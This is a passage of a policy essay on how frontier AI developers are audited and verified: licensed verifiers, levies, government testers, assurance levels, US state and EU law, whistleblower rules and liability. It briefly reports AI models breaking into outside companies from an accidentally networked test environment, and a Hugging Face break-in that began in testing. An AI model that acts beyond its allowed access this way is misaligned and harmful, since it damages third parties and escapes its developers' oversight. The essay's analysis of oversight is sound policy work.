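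That finding applies to the safety case and not necessarily to Google DeepMind, which has a Launch Review forum and escalation procedures that the document didn't describe. The reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, how they chose their thresholds, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

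A company can prepare for this kind of inspection too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He complains that Anthropic already keeps one framework for Californian law and another that it actually follows. An assessor would learn more from records that a company didn't write for assessors, such as those showing how often a safety objection has moved a launch date. An anonymous staff survey about pressure, like Boeing's in 2016, would be useful if an outsider ran it every year and published the results.

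The review took about four person-months, spread over three months because its members worked roughly one day a week. Six people working full time could do it in about three weeks, allowing for only one round of criticism. That would fit comfortably within Amodei's 60 days but not within Wang's initial ten days.

### When only one company slows down

Slower decisions at a careful company could send its customers to a careless one. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the chance of a serious failure is 1 per cent for the careful company's model and 3 per cent for its rival's. The average customer faces a 2 per cent risk. The careful company then adopts a long wait and a veto, which halve its risk to 0.5 per cent, but a fifth of its customers leave for the rival. With 40 per cent of the market at 0.5 per cent and 60 per cent at 3 per cent, the average risk is still 2 per cent.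 The reform lowers the average risk if fewer than a fifth of the customers leave. For some dangers, such as a model that escapes during testing, market share hardly matters, so losing customers would offset almost none of the reform's benefit.

How much business a developer loses by waiting is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the later training delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The loss may grow as AI does more of the research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports, so each week without the newest model puts a company further behind.

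Amodei proposes a law that binds every frontier developer, which would remove most of the advantage of rushing to beat domestic rivals. He opposes a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The same worry applies less strongly to long waits, since an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

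Competition is a much weaker excuse for neglecting the remedies that cause little delay. A company can write its approval criteria while the model is still training, and it can reword a survey or record a specialist's dissent in an afternoon.

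## Who should choose and pay auditors, and what does the law require?

A developer that made all of these changes would usually still hire the outsiders who check its work, and could hire different ones next time. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed other arrangements for these outside evaluators, whom they usually call auditors or verifiers. The main proposals differ in who can drop an auditor, who reads the full findings and who can stop a release.

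| Design | Who can drop the auditor? | Who sees the full findings? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | The developer | The developer, and anyone it agrees to show | The developer |
| The developer chooses from a licensed list | The developer, by switching to another firm on the list, or the state, by revoking the licence | The developer, and the state if the licence requires it | The developer, unless the law requires a certificate or lets the state step in |
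| A public body assigns auditors and pays them from a levy | The public body | The public body and the developer | The developer, unless the public body has that power too |
| A government agency runs the tests | Nobody outside government | The agency, and the developer if the agency shares them | The agency, if the law requires its approval |

A developer that can't choose its auditor can still decide to launch. As in Gujarat, someone other than the developer must be able to act on an honest report.

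### When the developer hires its own auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

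*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that in practice the auditor tests companies against their own standards. Such an audit could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but it would do much less about a hasty sign-off that followed the rules. If a framework lets the chief executive approve a launch after reading a report, the auditor can confirm that the report arrived and that the chief executive signed. A developer can also make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If audits are annual, a company that launches a model every two months would release about six between audits.

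According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, though the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Some secrecy is sensible because a full account of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help attackers, but a regulator could store the report securely. An auditor who doubts that any official will read the full version also has less reason to resist a client's edits.

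### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of licensing want the state to approve several *independent verification organisations* and let developers choose among them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time, and no independent institution would have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet.

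Freedman and Hadfield also argue that licensing would create a market for independent testing. Most of the experts now work for the companies that build the models. Steady demand from outside those companies would attract engineers and security researchers, and insurers could judge the risk using results they trust. The government would decide what result it wanted, and verifiers would work out how to test for it, so the methods could change faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for the scheme, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst. A Fathom commentary in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares verification to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. A crash test would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audits, as long as someone outside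 the company decides what counts as a pass.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, objects that in the leading proposals the developer typically selects and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Evidence from vehicle inspections supports the objection, since New York garages passed more cars when they had competitors nearby, even though they all held licences.

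Connecticut will test licensing in a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030. Under a law the governor signed in May 2026, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an official analysis of the bill written before it became law, explains that each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and how to measure it. A developer could therefore choose a verifier for its loose definition as well as its leniency, though the department must agree minimum standards with each verifier. Verifiers report to the attorney general every year. The department can revoke a verifier's approval if the verifier isn't independent, or if its poor methods let through a model that later caused the harm that verification was supposed to prevent.

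The threat of revocation after an accident would work slowly. A careless verifier that approved ten models a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, would have about a 74 per cent chance of finishing the three-year pilot without an accident. Repeat checks on a sample of its work, like those in Gujarat, would expose it much sooner.

CIO Dive reports that on 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how verifiers can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Developers don't have to use these verifiers or auditors.

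### Levies and government testers

If a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a levy, developers could not punish a strict auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. A levy of 0.1 per cent on one company's annual revenue of $50 billion would therefore pay for up to 50 such audits a year. Brundage and colleagues think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

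None of the American or European laws described here uses a levy to pay assigned auditors. The nearest American proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Authority, which would be funded by fees from AI companies and would manage federal testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), executives would also have to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. That could make executives more careful, but one who sincerely believes a biased assessment isn't committing perjury.

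A government agency has no client to please and can handle secrets that private testers can't. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In November 2026 he introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. An agency too understaffed to meet the deadline would then approve models by default. Without that rule, a backlog could hold up a harmless model for months.

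A government tester may also be only as strict as the government wants. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, agencies can examine models for up to 30 days before wider sharing, but only if the developer agrees. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

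### How deep an audit can go

An independent auditor with too little access may be no more useful than one who is friendly to the developer. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, describe four levels of assurance.

A *limited assurance* audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test several versions of one model through the developer's programming interface, read some internal documents and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but they couldn't tell whether the company's paperwork matched what its staff did.

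*Moderate assurance* takes months at least and is the level most relevant to a hasty sign-off. Auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, interview staff in several departments and read the records of release decisions. They could find that a team had run a test five times and reported the best score, or that a launch had gone ahead without a step company policy required. They would still miss problems in the parts they didn't sample, and they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI is long enough for this level but doesn't cover the company's release decisions.

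Under *high assurance*, auditors stay for years, see everything and review major decisions as managers make them. Someone other than the developer may pay. *Very high assurance* is meant to catch deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, and could help countries check that others are keeping an agreement. Either level might cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They recommended limited assurance for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

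A shortage of people may be harder to fix than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues thought that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI from outside the AI companies. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff, so a team of six at one developer would have taken roughly a third of its staff. Independence rules make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, but the companies employ most of the people who know how to do the work.

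Long audits are also hard to combine with frequent launches. If an audit takes four months and the developer replaces its model after three, the findings arrive too late. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals, and reviewing new models separately when they appear. Most of the auditing would then happen between launches without delaying them. But the quick review before a launch would still be under the same deadline pressure as the developer's own tests.

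### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in those assessments, but they don't have to use any.

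New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with SB 53's wording, as Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that December. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are now substantially alike, and Illinois's most notable addition is the compulsory audit.

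The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few evaluators. Meta had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

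Only the European code suggests how long testing should take (20 business days). California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut set no minimum, so a developer that gives its testers one week can comply with all four states' laws as long as it hasn't promised more.

California and New York both prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can usually approve an assessment too quickly without making one. California's SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A signer who has convinced themselves that the risk is low will meet the first condition and may well meet the second. Under Connecticut's pilot, a developer sued over an injury or property damage can normally use its verifier's certificate as evidence, but it loses that option if it materially misled the verifier.

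The size of the penalties matters too. In the earlier example, another round of testing would have left the developer $30 million worse off. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would barely change that calculation. The EU can fine a general-purpose AI provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, including for giving the regulator misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If skipping the test broke the law, a 2 per cent chance of that fine would cancel out the $30 million gained by skipping it. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order it off the market.

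### Employees who report a problem

California protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The special protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. Connecticut requires a similar channel by January 2027. Directors and officers must receive updates at least every quarter, except on allegations against themselves. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. Illinois also requires confidential channels, while New York left out a special whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

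These rules protect employees who report a hidden disaster better than those who report a rushed test. In Connecticut, an employee who reports a safety concern must reasonably believe that the developer's conduct poses a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, and California uses similar words. A specialist who thinks that a three-week test got one week may not believe anything so definite, because the test was too short to show whether such a danger exists.

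California's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over what he told METR, that part of the law might not have protected him. He believes the real reason was a warning he gave his managers, which could have qualified. A law could also protect anyone who gives relevant information to an auditor who is required to keep it confidential.

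### The White House accord and three federal bills

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. A company could meet that deadline by hiring a lenient firm.

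Congress had three serious proposals before it on 4 December, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on licensed private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it.
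- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

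The bills differ in how they would treat an inconclusive test. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs an evaluator's approval, so an evaluator that couldn't reach a conclusion, as Apollo couldn't with Claude Opus 4.6, might hold up the release. The original FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an inconclusive result is unlikely to meet that description. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators might do the most against selective reporting, because they could see the failed runs as well as the final score.

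Narrow definitions can make a strict rule ineffective. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

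Developers are also trying to shape the law. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly proposing that the government have the power to block unsafe models, so the company's position may have changed. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan because it would let developers hire their own auditors, while the government's AI standards centre would set the audit method but not the level of safety. Fathom prefers its own scheme, but the distinction is fair, because a government that sets only the method can ensure that auditors measure the risk properly and still leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

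### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Liability works without anyone in government deciding how many tests are enough. In the earlier example, the developer bore 20 per cent of the harm and skipped a round of testing that would have cost it $50 million in delay. If the law raised its share to 60 per cent, the round would be worth $60 million to the developer, and it would run the tests. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's draft, similarly argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best which ones are worth the money. Developers and their customers can divide the risk by contract, but a stranger whom the model harms has no contract and depends on the law.

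Certificates can weaken the developer's incentive to do the extra round. If a verifier's approval persuaded courts to halve the developer's share to 10 per cent, that round would be worth only $10 million to the developer. The public could still benefit if the verifier reliably caught flaws before launch, but a lenient verifier would leave it with a weaker incentive for the developer and no reliable outside check.

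Liability is a weaker deterrent once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Compulsory insurance would help by adding other people's money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer and lose their capital if a defined disaster happens. If a developer needs $10 billion of cover and investors put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent a year, they will want at least $100 million a year. If a poor safety report raises their estimate to 2 per cent, they will want at least $200 million a year for the next bond. The developer would then face an immediate, certain cost for a risk that otherwise seems distant. But $10 billion would cover only 1 per cent of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and investors may not be able to price something that has never happened.

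The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to restrict cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models a client uses or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, yet insurers in that market never built a way to verify their clients' precautions.

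Insurers may also not want to look for weaknesses in a client's systems, because an insurer that finds one and fails to act on it can face a claim itself. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* recounts this problem from experience in the cyber market. When insurers compete and nobody knows the true risk, the one that underestimates it most can offer the lowest price, and a developer free to choose its insurer will be tempted to accept. Unlike a lenient auditor, that insurer would eventually pay for its mistake, but perhaps only after the disaster.

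Some harms are also hard to trace. If a person uses three companies' models and a library to make a weapon, a court may never establish which of them was decisive. Even with one model, the victims would need evidence of what the developer knew and which tests it skipped, and the developer holds most of that evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this opacity makes liability harder to establish and proposes standard safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. The Illinois rule on keeping unredacted audit reports could help, since a court might order a company to produce one.

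But the prospect of a lawsuit can also make people write less down. A specialist's written dissent would help the signer before a launch, but it would also be among the first documents a victim's lawyer asked for afterwards, so a company might tell its staff to raise doubts only in conversation. Lawmakers could discourage this by requiring developers to record safety objections and treating a missing record as evidence against the company.
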